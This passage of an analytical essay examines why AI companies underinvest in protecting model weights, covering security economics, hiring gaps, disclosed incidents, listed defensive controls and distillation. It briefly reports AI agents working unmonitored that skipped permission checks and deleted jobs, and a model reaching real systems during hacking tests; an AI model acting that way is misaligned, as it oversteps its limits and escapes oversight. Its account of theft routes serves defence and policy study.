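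If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, L is 200 units. The company should spend √(0.5 × 200) − 1 = 9 units, or $90 million, which leaves a 5 percent risk. If the theft would cost everyone combined $200 billion, L is 20,000 units. The best amount to spend for the public is √(0.5 × 20,000) − 1 = 99 units, or $990 million, which leaves a 0.5 percent risk.

The company stops at $90 million because spending another $10 million would lower the risk only from 5 percent to about 4.5 percent. That would save the company $9.1 million on average, less than the extra $10 million, but it would save society as a whole $909 million. Spending $990 million would cost the company an extra $900 million and save it $90 million on average, while reducing the total expected harm by $9 billion.

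The loss to society is 100 times the company's, but the public would want only 11 times as much spending on security, because each extra dollar buys less protection than the last.

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophic losses or for national assets. It assumes a decision-maker who cares only about the average outcome, but most people would pay extra to avoid a disaster. Accounting for that would raise the public's figure above $990 million.

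### How much depends on the curve

The model's best-known result is an upper limit on spending. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both families of curves they studied, a company should never spend more than 1/e (about 37 percent) of its expected loss, where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For the kind of curve in the example, the limit is 25 percent. The company in the example spends 9 percent of the $1 billion it expects to lose without extra protection.

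This limit does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found curves that meet all of the original conditions but for which the best amount to spend is close to 50 percent of the expected loss. After relaxing one smoothness condition, Willemson got close to 100 percent. Willemson also saw no reason to assume that any curve in either of the original families describes a real system.

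The choice of curve also affects the gap between what the company would spend and what the public would want it to spend. The table below uses the same invented losses, $2 billion for the company and $200 billion for everyone, and changes only the curve, meaning what the money achieves.

| What spending achieves | Best for the company | Best for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk falls as 0.5/(z + 1) | $90 million, leaving a 5% risk | $990 million, leaving 0.5% |
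| Every $10 million halves the risk | $61 million, leaving 0.7% | $128 million, leaving 0.007% |
| Nothing helps except a $1 billion package, which cuts the risk from 50% to 5% | Nothing, leaving 50% | $1 billion, leaving 5% |

How much the externality matters depends on the engineering question of how quickly protection improves as a company spends more. If every $10 million halves the risk, the externality hardly matters, because the company will cut the risk below 1 percent out of self-interest. If only the complete package works, the company will buy none of it, because it would be paying $1 billion to save $900 million.

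### When partial protection buys nothing

Protection against criminals probably improves gradually as a company spends more. Criminals look for easy targets, so each weakness the company removes sends some of them elsewhere. But a state that has made one company's weights a priority can keep trying. If it has ten workable ways in and the company closes six, the state uses one of the other four. Further spending then adds no protection against that state unless the company closes those four too.

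Gordon and Loeb recognised that their limit on spending would not hold in such cases. Their proof assumes that even a small sum improves security, and they note that if security has a large enough fixed cost, the company should invest nothing. Spending can also fail to pay in their second family of curves, where highly vulnerable information is very expensive to protect. In one numerical example, extra spending pays only if an attack's initial chance of success is between about 10 and 70 percent. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves.

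A company could reasonably apply this to its weights. SL3 protects it against criminals and ordinary insiders, who might sell the model to competitors. SL4 and SL5 cost much more, and if the company doubts that they would stop a determined state, staying at SL3 is best for its shareholders.

The companies' behaviour fits this account. Citing the Financial Times, Free Press Journal (2026) reports that security assessments place both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Anthropic also narrowed its own security standard, ASL-3, in May 2025, according to the revision history of its scaling policy (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all employees working for a state, so Anthropic could meet the standard without being able to stop them.

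But a company on its way to SL4 would also be at SL3 for a while, so being at SL3 now doesn't prove that it has decided to stop there. The threshold is also probably less sharp than in the table. Ladish points out in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that even leading states have to choose their targets carefully. They rely on flaws that software makers haven't discovered, which can cost millions of dollars to find and may become useless once a victim notices the attack. Partial protection forces an attacker to use more of these flaws and makes the attack more likely to be noticed, so it should deter a state that is only moderately interested, even if it can't stop one that is determined to get the weights.

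Ladish also gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs the United States had every reason to protect. The country spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property, and China still stole many of the designs, partly by breaking into less secure contractors and working its way to others. Even if companies had as much reason as the public to protect model weights, that would not be enough to keep the weights safe from a top state, because securing them would still be difficult.

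### Security costs time

Money is not the main obstacle for the richest companies. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to thezvi. The $990 million in the example would be less than 1 percent of what it has left. Anthropic could therefore afford much more security, but it would still lose money by spending $10 million to save $9.1 million.

The greater drawback is slower research. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' defences, told the Financial Times that they would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. Free Press Journal notes that these measures could slow the development of new models.

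The security plans Anthropic published in 2024 show how protecting weights can slow research. Employees would get temporary access to the weights only after giving a reason, logging in with a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. Researchers would work through tools that don't give them direct access to the weights, and their computers would run only approved software. Each of these steps may take minutes, but a large research team runs into them constantly, and the delays add up when the result of one experiment determines what to try next.

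Even a small slowdown is expensive at this scale. Anthropic uses at least $11.9 billion of computing a year for training, research and internal work. If security rules wasted 1 percent of that, Anthropic would lose $119 million a year, more than the company in the example spends on security. Adding the cost of lost time to z raises the cost of each security measure, so a company that calculates properly will buy fewer.

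Delay also hurts the public, because useful models arrive later. But when delay makes Anthropic lose customers to OpenAI, much of Anthropic's loss is OpenAI's gain. Anthropic counts its full loss when deciding how much to spend on security, while the public would subtract OpenAI's gain. From the public's point of view, Anthropic therefore overestimates the harm from delay as well as underestimating the harm from theft.

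This is less true if the competitor is in a rival country. If Anthropic lost its lead over Chinese developers, many Americans would see that as a loss for the United States, so they would be less willing to give up speed for security.

### The race makes delay more expensive

The Associated Press reports that Amodei thinks the American AI companies are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would use up about 12 percent of a 12-month lead, 23 percent of a six-month lead, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor.

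Each week of delay also sets a company back more than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier. thezvi also reads the company's share filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve AI. If a better model speeds up work on the next one, a company that falls slightly behind could fall further behind with each generation.

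Anthropic acknowledges the conflict in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which requires the company to publish a roadmap of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. According to the policy, this work requires different teams to cooperate and sometimes make sacrifices, and it can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Publishing the goals is meant to create pressure to do the work anyway. The quoted remark covers all four subjects, but it applies to security at least as well as to the others, since security rules affect every researcher.

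The same policy shows how competition can weaken a company's promises. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risks of its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace an AI company's researchers, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects but not SL4, and it reported in April 2026 that it had started the projects.

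Anthropic would accept a much longer delay in one situation. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it promises to delay development for as long as it takes to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. So Anthropic thinks the protection would be worth a delay, but not if the delay meant falling behind competitors.

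The main reason is that one company can't protect the public by securing only its own model if a thief can steal an equally good one elsewhere. Suppose three companies have equally good models, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being stolen. The chance that at least one is stolen is about 14 percent. If one company cuts its risk to 0.5 percent, the overall chance falls only to about 10 percent. If all three do so, it falls to 1.5 percent. Each company would bear the full cost of its improvement, but most of the public benefit depends on the other two.

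In reality the thefts would not be independent, because a thief can choose the easiest target. This gives each company a selfish reason to be more secure than its competitors, even if that only diverts the thief to one of them. A company might then spend more than the direct harm to itself would justify, without making the public much safer. This advantage mostly disappears against a state that has the resources to try all three.

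Although security work can slow a company down, a company that thinks theft is likely also has a competitive reason to do more of it. If China stole Anthropic's best model, Anthropic would immediately lose much of its lead over Chinese developers. Suppose a theft would erase the whole lead and a six-week delay for security work would erase 12 to 23 percent of it. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of theft by at least that many percentage points. Whether six weeks of work can achieve that is uncertain. The comparison also leaves out American competitors, who would gain from the delay whether or not anyone stole the model.

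### What a company gains by protecting its weights

According to Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, AI companies, their lobbyists and some policymakers argue that companies already have enough reason to protect their models, because they want to avoid both a technical catastrophe and Chinese dominance. Arnold replies that no commercial company can be expected to defend itself alone against a determined state. That reply is about ability rather than motive, since even a strongly motivated company could be unable to do it.

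The best argument that companies have strong motives to protect their model weights is how much the weights are worth. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion at the end of November, Scripps News reports, and its business depends on its models. The $2 billion private loss in the example may therefore be much too low. If a theft reduced the company's value by 1 percent, the loss would be $13 billion. On the example's first curve, that would justify spending $245 million, leaving a 2 percent risk. A fall of 10 percent would justify spending almost $800 million, close to the $990 million the public would want.

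A theft might not reduce the company's value by that much. Investors are paying mostly for future models and customers, and a better model may replace the stolen one within months. The value would fall further if the thief also took the company's research methods, or if investors concluded that it couldn't protect anything it built. Nobody can estimate this well, but a private loss of tens of billions of dollars is plausible for a company of Anthropic's size.

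Investors have at least not objected to a short delay. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent on the day it announced that it would postpone training. Tech Trenches warns against attributing too much of the rise to the announcement, because the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is still hard to reconcile with the idea that investors punish every week of delay, though it doesn't show that they value security.

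Responsible companies may also find it easier to hire. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes Amodei as saying that he asked new employees to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Amodei says that those companies then nearly always took more interest in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Zvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention the practice because they want the job. Amodei also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Zvi agrees that the company sometimes does this, but not always.

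Customers put less reliable pressure on a company to secure its weights. They want the company to protect their own data, and a thief who copies only the weights takes none of it. Many measures protect both customer data and weights, such as giving fewer employees standing access to servers. Measures that protect only the weights, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the cluster, are harder to sell to customers.

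The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. In 2022 Anthropic had two part-time security staff, one of them Ladish. By February 2024, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the team had grown to a few dozen people and was due to double soon. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI moved engineers from other work onto security. No law set the size of these efforts, so private motives, including the founders' own concern about AI, must have driven much of this growth.

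### How far private motives can go

Ladish expected companies' own incentives to take them to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. This still seems about right. Companies will pay for measures that also protect customer data, prevent outages or keep out criminals, because they get most of the benefit. They have much less reason to pay for measures that help only against the most capable states, slow down research and do the public little good unless competitors adopt them too. Gekker and colleagues therefore list public investment in security measures that companies "cannot justify commercially" as one of their priorities.

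Cost alone may not rule out SL5 for the largest companies. Ladish's rough guess in 2024, when AI companies were far smaller, was that it would take about a third of a company's budget. For Anthropic, a third of computing costs alone would be about $8 billion a year. That spending would pay for itself if it cut the annual risk of theft from 50 to 5 percent and a theft cost the company more than about $18 billion, or 1.4 percent of its market value. If it cut the risk from 10 to 1 percent instead, a theft would have to cost more than about $89 billion, or 7 percent. These losses are large but not absurd. For a company this rich, lost time and competition are probably bigger obstacles than the expense.

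John Carlin, a former US Justice Department official, told Axios (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024) that some of the smaller AI companies he had advised had not thought about espionage at all, especially those whose investors wanted a product quickly. Such a company spends less on security than its own interests justify, and some of what it needs is cheap, such as a list of its secrets and who can open them. But it also has less to lose than Anthropic. If it develops a model that is nearly as dangerous, a theft could harm the public almost as much, but the company might find it worth spending only a small fraction of what Anthropic would to prevent one.

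## Why do so few security specialists and researchers enter the field?

A company that decides to spend more on protecting its weights still has to find people who can do the work. In the short run, higher pay mostly moves the same specialists between employers. If Anthropic hires an engineer from RAND, it becomes better protected, but the field doesn't grow. Even hiring from a cloud company may not add anyone, because those engineers may already help protect the models the company hosts. The field grows when people join from jobs unrelated to frontier models, but several barriers discourage them.

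### The scarcest skills

Chaver considers three groups especially scarce:

- mid-career security engineers from frontier AI companies, large cloud providers or national security work
- engineers who have worked in depth with AI systems, especially their infrastructure and hardware
- people who can win over policymakers or industry, including by writing technical standards

The first group, mid-career engineers, is the hardest to enlarge because their experience takes much longer to gain than a six-month course allows. 80,000 Hours agrees about infrastructure and hardware, and also says that few people combine deep security experience with a solid understanding of modern AI systems.

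The companies' job adverts show the wide mix of skills the work requires. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* covers hardware, firmware (the software built into a device), the systems that run programs across thousands of servers, and the storage that holds the weights. One project is to encrypt checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. OpenAI also wants experience of securing data centres from construction onwards. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026), a role on the team that designs the encryption protecting weights, requires at least eight years of software engineering experience and deep security expertise. Anthropic calls the work "largely greenfield", meaning there is little existing design to build on.

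Each requirement greatly reduces the pool of candidates. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose five million people work in cybersecurity, one in 50 has secured very large computing clusters, and one in 50 has worked on state-level attack or defence. If the two kinds of experience were unrelated, only 2,000 people would have both. A team can divide the skills among its members. Anthropic, for example, expects its new engineer to take charge of only one or two of four areas, but a nonprofit with six employees can't divide the work so finely.

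80,000 Hours advises security specialists to learn about AI, which they can mostly teach themselves, because an AI specialist would take much longer to become good at security. Most candidates will therefore have to come from existing security jobs, which they need a reason to leave.

### Little to practise on and little to show

A student of capability research can rent a chip, train a small model and see within hours whether an idea raised its score on a public benchmark. Weight security offers few exercises like this. An outsider can download an open-weight model but can't reproduce an AI company's cluster of many thousands of chips, its private software or the habits of the researchers who use them. Chaver says technical groups outside the companies need feedback from those companies, or staff who have worked there, to make anything usable.

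Feedback is also slower. If a year passes with no known theft of the weights, the defences may have worked, nobody may have tried, or a thief may have succeeded unnoticed. 80,000 Hours warns newcomers that their colleagues may have no security experience and give them little feedback, that their work may soon be outdated, and that what they build may not be used much.

Secrecy makes good work hard to show to the next employer. A security engineer who finds a serious weakness in a company's cluster can't publish it until it is fixed, and may never be allowed to describe the system around it. This matters most to academics, whose careers depend on papers. Researchers do publish some work on weight security, but it tends to concern problems they can study on public models. Chaver thinks academic security researchers could help design very secure systems, but finds them hard to fit into projects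 that companies will adopt. Incentives may be part of the reason, since a new attack makes a better paper than a reliable way to install an old defence.

Capability researchers at frontier companies can't publish everything either, because their best methods are trade secrets. But once their models are public, everyone can see how good they are, while a security engineer's success is usually invisible from outside the company.

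Knowledge of how states attack is even harder to pass on. Many people who have it learned it in classified work, so they can't publish it or discuss it freely with a new employer. Newcomers who want to learn directly from secret cases, such as those behind some entries on RAND's list of attacks, need a security clearance. 80,000 Hours says that being able to get a clearance keeps important options open, and that being able to work in the United States also helps. Many of the AI industry's technical workers are foreign and would struggle to meet both conditions.

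### What the jobs pay

Frontier companies pay their security staff very well, but some of the alternatives pay better. The table compares the two weight security jobs described above with other jobs the same companies advertised in 2026. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* is a capability research job. OpenAI's research post involves attacking the company's own agent products to find their weaknesses.

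| Job | Advertised annual salary | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, software security, including weights | $405,000–485,000 | $445,000 |
| Anthropic, pretraining research | $350,000–850,000 | $600,000 |
| OpenAI, infrastructure security, including weights | $266,000–445,000 | $355,500 |
| OpenAI, offensive security for agent products | $347,000–490,000 | $418,500 |
| OpenAI, research | $380,000–500,000 | $440,000 |

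The midpoint salary for research is about 35 percent higher than for weight security at Anthropic and 24 percent higher at OpenAI. The jobs may differ in seniority, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic's lowest pretraining salary is below its lowest security salary, but its top pretraining salary is 75 percent higher than its top security salary, which could influence an ambitious engineer early in their career.

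Most security engineers couldn't move into pretraining research, so this pay gap probably doesn't explain their choices. It matters more for the AI infrastructure engineers whom Chaver finds scarce, because they can work on either security or capabilities. For a security specialist, the relevant alternative is another security job, and the midpoint of OpenAI's pay range is 18 percent higher for its offensive security role than for its infrastructure role.

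OpenAI offers equity for all three jobs in the table, and Anthropic includes it in the package for full-time employees, so equity doesn't favour research within a company. But it puts nonprofits and government at a disadvantage, because neither can offer shares in a company worth over a trillion dollars. 80,000 Hours says that nonprofits and small companies can match the salaries of other security jobs, while government pays less. A nonprofit can therefore compete with a bank to hire a security engineer, but it can hardly compete with Anthropic.

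The vacancies suggest strong demand for security staff. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* listed about 24 jobs in security, IT and physical security, and about 67 in AI research and engineering, some of which concerned safety or education. That is nearly three research vacancies for each security vacancy, while the earlier estimates put capability researchers at between 5 and 42 for each security worker. Security's share of the vacancies therefore seems to have been larger than its share of the staff, perhaps because Anthropic was expanding security faster than research or found those jobs harder to fill. The 24 jobs included hardware security and insider-risk investigation, which are closely related to protecting weights, but also IT support and compliance with health-data rules, which are not.

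Anthropic reassigned product engineers to security that same month. It could hardly have hired as many specialists in a few weeks, whatever salary it offered.

Anthropic first posted the software security job in February 2026 and still listed it in late August. By then, its advert for a *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) had been up for 19 months. But Anthropic accepts applications for the software security job on a rolling basis and may have hired several people through one advert. The long listings are therefore good evidence of continuing demand, but weaker evidence of a shortage.

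### A founder whose evidence was classified

Specialists who don't want to work for an AI company can choose from only a few technical groups outside the companies. Very few firms in the wider security market, which 80,000 Hours calls crowded, work on defence against states. Someone with the right experience could start a company instead, as Harriet Farlow did in Australia.

Farlow had studied physics, advised the Australian navy and air force on data projects, and worked for a start-up in New York before joining the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency. She became an acting technical director in its AI Hub. The agency took AI security very seriously, but in 2022 most of the private organisations she met at conferences had never heard of it. She founded Mileva Security Labs in 2023 to tell such organisations about it.

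No grants funded such work at the time, so Mileva had to find customers. Farlow told UNSW BusinessThink, in *Harriet Farlow's AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*, that she was asking people to care about something unfamiliar when "the only evidence for this was classified". Some potential clients replied that they used Microsoft, so security was Microsoft's responsibility. Mileva won contracts and some investment, but large organisations took so long to approve and pay for work that the company ran out of money for salaries. Farlow, who had been paying her staff instead of herself, had to let most of them go. She could not afford a place to live and considered quitting.

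The company recovered by selling consulting and training. About two and a half years after its founding, it won a contract from the Australian Bureau of Statistics to write what Farlow calls the first AI security policy for a government department outside national security. A grant from a funder called Foresight also supported a year of research on AI security incidents, in partnership with two universities, according to Black Hat MEA's *Harriet Farlow*. Pandagle (2026), in *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios*, reports that Farlow had avoided venture capital because she didn't want investors pressing for short-term profit.

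Mileva mainly helps ordinary organisations use AI securely, so its difficulties are only indirect evidence about weight security. A start-up that protects weights would have better-informed customers, since frontier companies know that states want their models. But it would have far fewer customers, and losing one or two could put it out of business. It would also face Farlow's problem, because a former intelligence officer can't show a customer the secret reports that justify an expensive defence.

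### Security professionals and people worried about advanced AI

Millions of people work in security, but few have joined the people who worry about catastrophes from advanced AI. Each group has reasons to avoid the other.

A typical security professional's employer wants protection against ransomware, leaks of customer data and regulatory fines, and has no frontier model to steal. Vendors have also spent years selling security teams "AI" products that did little, so claims about dangerously powerful AI can sound like more marketing, or like science fiction. A more substantive objection is that if AI security comes to mean protecting a few American companies from China, specialists may neglect flaws in the models that hospitals and banks already use, such as how easily an attacker can trick them into revealing private data. Those flaws affect more people today, though a stolen frontier model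 could do more damage at once.

People worried about advanced AI often see ordinary security work as too concerned with modest, present-day harms. 80,000 Hours shares this view, pointing out that many people already work on such harms and far fewer on the worst cases. But it also says that most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience, and that some don't realise when their ideas repeat existing security work. A specialist who joins them may have to spend a lot of time explaining the basics.

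AI safety researchers also have arguments for choosing other subjects. Chaver lists several and calls them reasonable:

- A superintelligent AI would get past any defence, so aligning it matters more.
- Good security may be too expensive, or people may be too easy to manipulate.
- Other neglected fields may be even smaller and at least as important.
- Better security might concentrate power, or tempt a rival to strike first.

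The first argument is weak when the thieves are human, because a state can steal a model long before anyone builds a superintelligent one. The last is harder to answer, because a company does keep more of the power its weights confer if nobody can steal them. Chaver argues in favour of security work because its problems are well defined, specialists have already developed many of the techniques, and the work stays useful if a new kind of AI replaces today's language models.

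Recent models may bring the two groups closer. 80,000 Hours reports that the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in their first month with Anthropic's Mythos model than in the previous year. Results like this give security engineers a reason to take AI seriously without relying on thought experiments. But the most obvious next job for those engineers is using AI to find and fix bugs, which competes with weight security for the same people.

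### Advice, grants and courses

Several programmes try to make entry easier. Besides Coefficient Giving's career-change grants, Chaver recommends Heron, an organisation that advises on information security careers. 80,000 Hours recommends technical fellowships such as MATS, Astra and SPAR for people early in their careers, and lists Coefficient Giving's Navigators Incubator, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures for founders. Anthropic's fellowship has an AI security track alongside tracks in safety, reinforcement learning and the performance of AI systems, so it also trains people for capability research. Mileva is developing its own training course.

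Chaver doesn't say how many people Heron or the grants have brought into the field, and 80,000 Hours gives no placement figures for the programmes it recommends. Such figures would be useful because even a small programme could make a visible difference. Chaver counted 30 to 40 contributors to work on theft, so adding ten a year would enlarge that group by a quarter to a third in the first year.

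The most useful programmes are probably those for people who already have relevant experience. An engineer with ten years at a cloud company may need only a few months' income, some knowledge of AI and an introduction to an employer. A new graduate also needs years of work experience.

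## Is the effort too small for the job?

Whether a security team is big enough depends more on which thieves it can stop than on how its size compares with the research department's. The weights at OpenAI and Anthropic are probably fairly safe from ordinary criminals but not from a determined state, so the effort is too small for anyone who wants protection from states. The evidence on whether more research would fix that is weaker.

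### How secure the companies are now

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. It cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, said it couldn't verify the report. Free Press Journal quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, as saying that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what they would need against China.

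The companies didn't dispute the rating in the replies Protothema reports. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment, and that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter on which government and industry had to cooperate. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

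Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page account of the dangers its models pose, had already conceded in August that the company cannot protect its model weights from every attacker. A security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the appendix on weights. The company's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws in one attack. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop these attackers.

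This is better evidence than the anonymous rating, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own defences. The part about other developers is less reliable, because it makes Anthropic look no worse than its competitors and Anthropic can't know exactly how well they guard their weights. Google DeepMind, which the reported ratings don't cover, can draw on Google's much larger security department.

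The appendix also lists ten of Anthropic's controls:

| Control | How it hinders a thief |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | Copying a huge file takes long enough for someone to notice |
| Two-party approval for access to weights | One dishonest employee or stolen account isn't enough |
| Lists of approved programs | An intruder's own tools won't run |
| Hardware security keys | A stolen password is useless without the physical device |
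| Device authorisation | Only registered computers can connect |
| Restrictions on cloud storage locations | Nobody can copy the weights to a storage account elsewhere |
| Hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts | A hijacked session soon expires |
| Network segmentation | A break-in to one part of the network doesn't open the rest |
| Central monitoring | Unusual activity sets off an alarm |
| Checks on where a command comes from | Sensitive commands fail unless they come from an approved location |

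Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but it redacted the caveats and doesn't say which six they apply to. Outsiders therefore know what kinds of protection the company has but not how complete that protection is.

Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives thieves more places to try. Attackers' AI tools are improving faster than defences. As the company closes other ways to access its models, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. If Anthropic is right, a security effort that stays the same size will protect them less well each year.

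### No confirmed theft, and why that means little

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of the weights of a leading closed model. That was already the position in December 2025, the cut-off for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks by an international group of experts, and the break-ins disclosed since then haven't changed it. (The leaks at Meta and Mistral that RAND counted involved copies that the companies had shared with selected outsiders.)

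Intruders have taken things other than model weights. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts how a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The key let them use Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took weights or customer data, or got into the company's core networks.

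This record is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the company might not notice a theft, and a state that wanted to use a stolen model for espionage would keep quiet about it. Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip. It also ran contractors' traffic for eleven months without its usual filters against biological weapons, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. In another case, AI agents worked unmonitored on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and staff found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs.

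None of these incidents was a theft, and moving terabytes past a bandwidth limit is easier to notice than misusing a key. But they show that Anthropic, which discloses more about its mistakes than it has to, has found serious problems late or by luck.

The more likely a theft is to become public, the more reassuring the lack of any report is. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model at 30 percent. If one in five such thefts became public, the lack of any report should lower that estimate only to about 26 percent. If four in five did, it should fall to about 8 percent. The first assumption seems closer to the truth for a careful intelligence service.

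The silence doesn't suggest a hidden theft either, and there is a little evidence against one. Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused people linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of having 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to improve Alibaba's Qwen models. With Claude's weights, Alibaba could have produced the same answers on its own chips without Anthropic seeing them, so it probably didn't have the weights that summer. This is much weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence services, which might not share a stolen model with a private company.

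### Would ordinary security practice be enough?

Some people in the industry think that the companies mainly need to apply established security practice thoroughly, and that little new research is necessary. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' joint nonprofit, takes roughly this position. Anthropic's list of controls fits it, since well-defended companies in other industries use nearly all of the same measures. Many of the failures that the companies have disclosed fit it too:

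| Failure | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Contractors got a key to Anthropic's models | Repairing a flaw in a data-collection platform |
| Anthropic's filters and their records were off for eleven months | Regular checks that the filters were running |
| Unmonitored agents deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster | Removing old instructions that let agents skip permission checks |
| Claude reached real companies' systems during hacking tests | Checking that the test environment had no internet connection |
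| Hackers got into OpenAI's shared code repository through employees' ChatGPT accounts | Better account security, and narrower access to the code |

None of these remedies requires inventing anything. RAND similarly says that, for algorithmic secrets, the measures at the lower security levels closely match good practice that most frontier developers might already follow.

However, the failures that companies discover are likely to be the simple ones. If a state used an unknown flaw to get in, copied what it wanted and removed its traces, the theft wouldn't appear in any list of known incidents. Such lists therefore make ordinary practice look more adequate than it is.

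The ordinary practice of installing updates quickly protects a company from flaws that the software's maker has found and fixed, but not from flaws that only the attacker knows about. To guard against those, the company needs a system that stays secure after one part fails, which at SL4 and SL5 means specialised hardware.

Anthropic evidently doesn't think existing methods are enough against state attackers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi quotes the company's plan for "moonshot R&D for security", projects that would look for unconventional ways to resist the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic plans to complete them by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research. thezvi describes the progress so far on this and three related goals as marginal.

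So the objection is mostly right about criminals and careless mistakes, but it doesn't answer the concern about states.

### Stolen weights lose their value quickly

A stolen model also gives a thief an advantage only until everyone else has one as good. For example, if the best open-weight model were three months behind the best closed ones, and a thief needed a month to copy a closed model and get it running, the advantage would last about two months. After that, anyone could download a comparable model, which would also lack the developer's safeguards.

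This objection is serious because, if open models are that close behind, even perfect security against theft would delay a danger by only a few months. A post on ai.rud.is describes GLM-5.3, a freely available model, as equally capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which would mean the gap has already closed in one case. But the post gives no test results, and two models of similar overall ability can differ in hacking, one of the abilities a hostile state would most want.

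A few months can matter a lot in hacking. When Anthropic judged that its Mythos models were a big step forward in hacking ability, it held them back from general release and gave selected organisations access so that they could secure critical software first. A thief with the same model could have looked for flaws in that software and exploited them before anyone had fixed them. Once the flaws are fixed, the model is much less useful for attacking that software.

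A company's best model may also be one that it doesn't sell. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, that it plans to keep for internal use. On a test of diagnosing problems from the company's own research, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Its lead was much smaller on a broader index of ability, where thezvi estimated it at only about a month of progress. If a company's best internal model were usually a month ahead of its public ones, the thief in the example would start four months ahead of open models instead of three.

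The advantage would last much longer if the thief could come back. A state with permanent access to a company's systems could copy each new model as the company finished it, and would never fall behind. Finding and removing intruders is therefore more important than preventing any single theft.

A short lag weakens the case for protecting every copy of every model against states. Companies keep the weights of their public models in many data centres, which have to be connected to the internet to serve customers. Raising all of those data centres to SL5 would be enormously expensive, and free models would soon match the ones inside. The case is much stronger for protecting unreleased models, and new models while they are far ahead in hacking or AI research. That is a smaller job, but the companies can't do it yet either.

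### Other ways to get the same abilities

Thieves can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its outputs. Anthropic counts an unauthorised attempt to do this, known as distillation, as successful if it collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and noticeably improves the other model at coding, hacking or biology. The exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba were about 15,000 times that volume. Volume alone doesn't show how much Alibaba's Qwen improved, but the effort suggests that whoever collected the exchanges expected a benefit.

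Anthropic's defences against distillation are still new. Anthropic shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. A smaller model also rewrites much of what the main model writes between actions, because that text would help someone train a copy. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from its service. The copies gained clearly less in coding and hacking once the defences were in place, but the results for biology were mixed. As of 15 July, the cutoff date for the August report, the defences applied only to Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

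Anthropic's own expectation suggests that better weight security is useful even if distillation works this well, because each defence is worth more when the other is good. Thieves choose the easiest route, so if Anthropic makes distillation harder and leaves the weights as they are, more thieves will try to steal the weights, and securing only the weights will lead more of them to distil.

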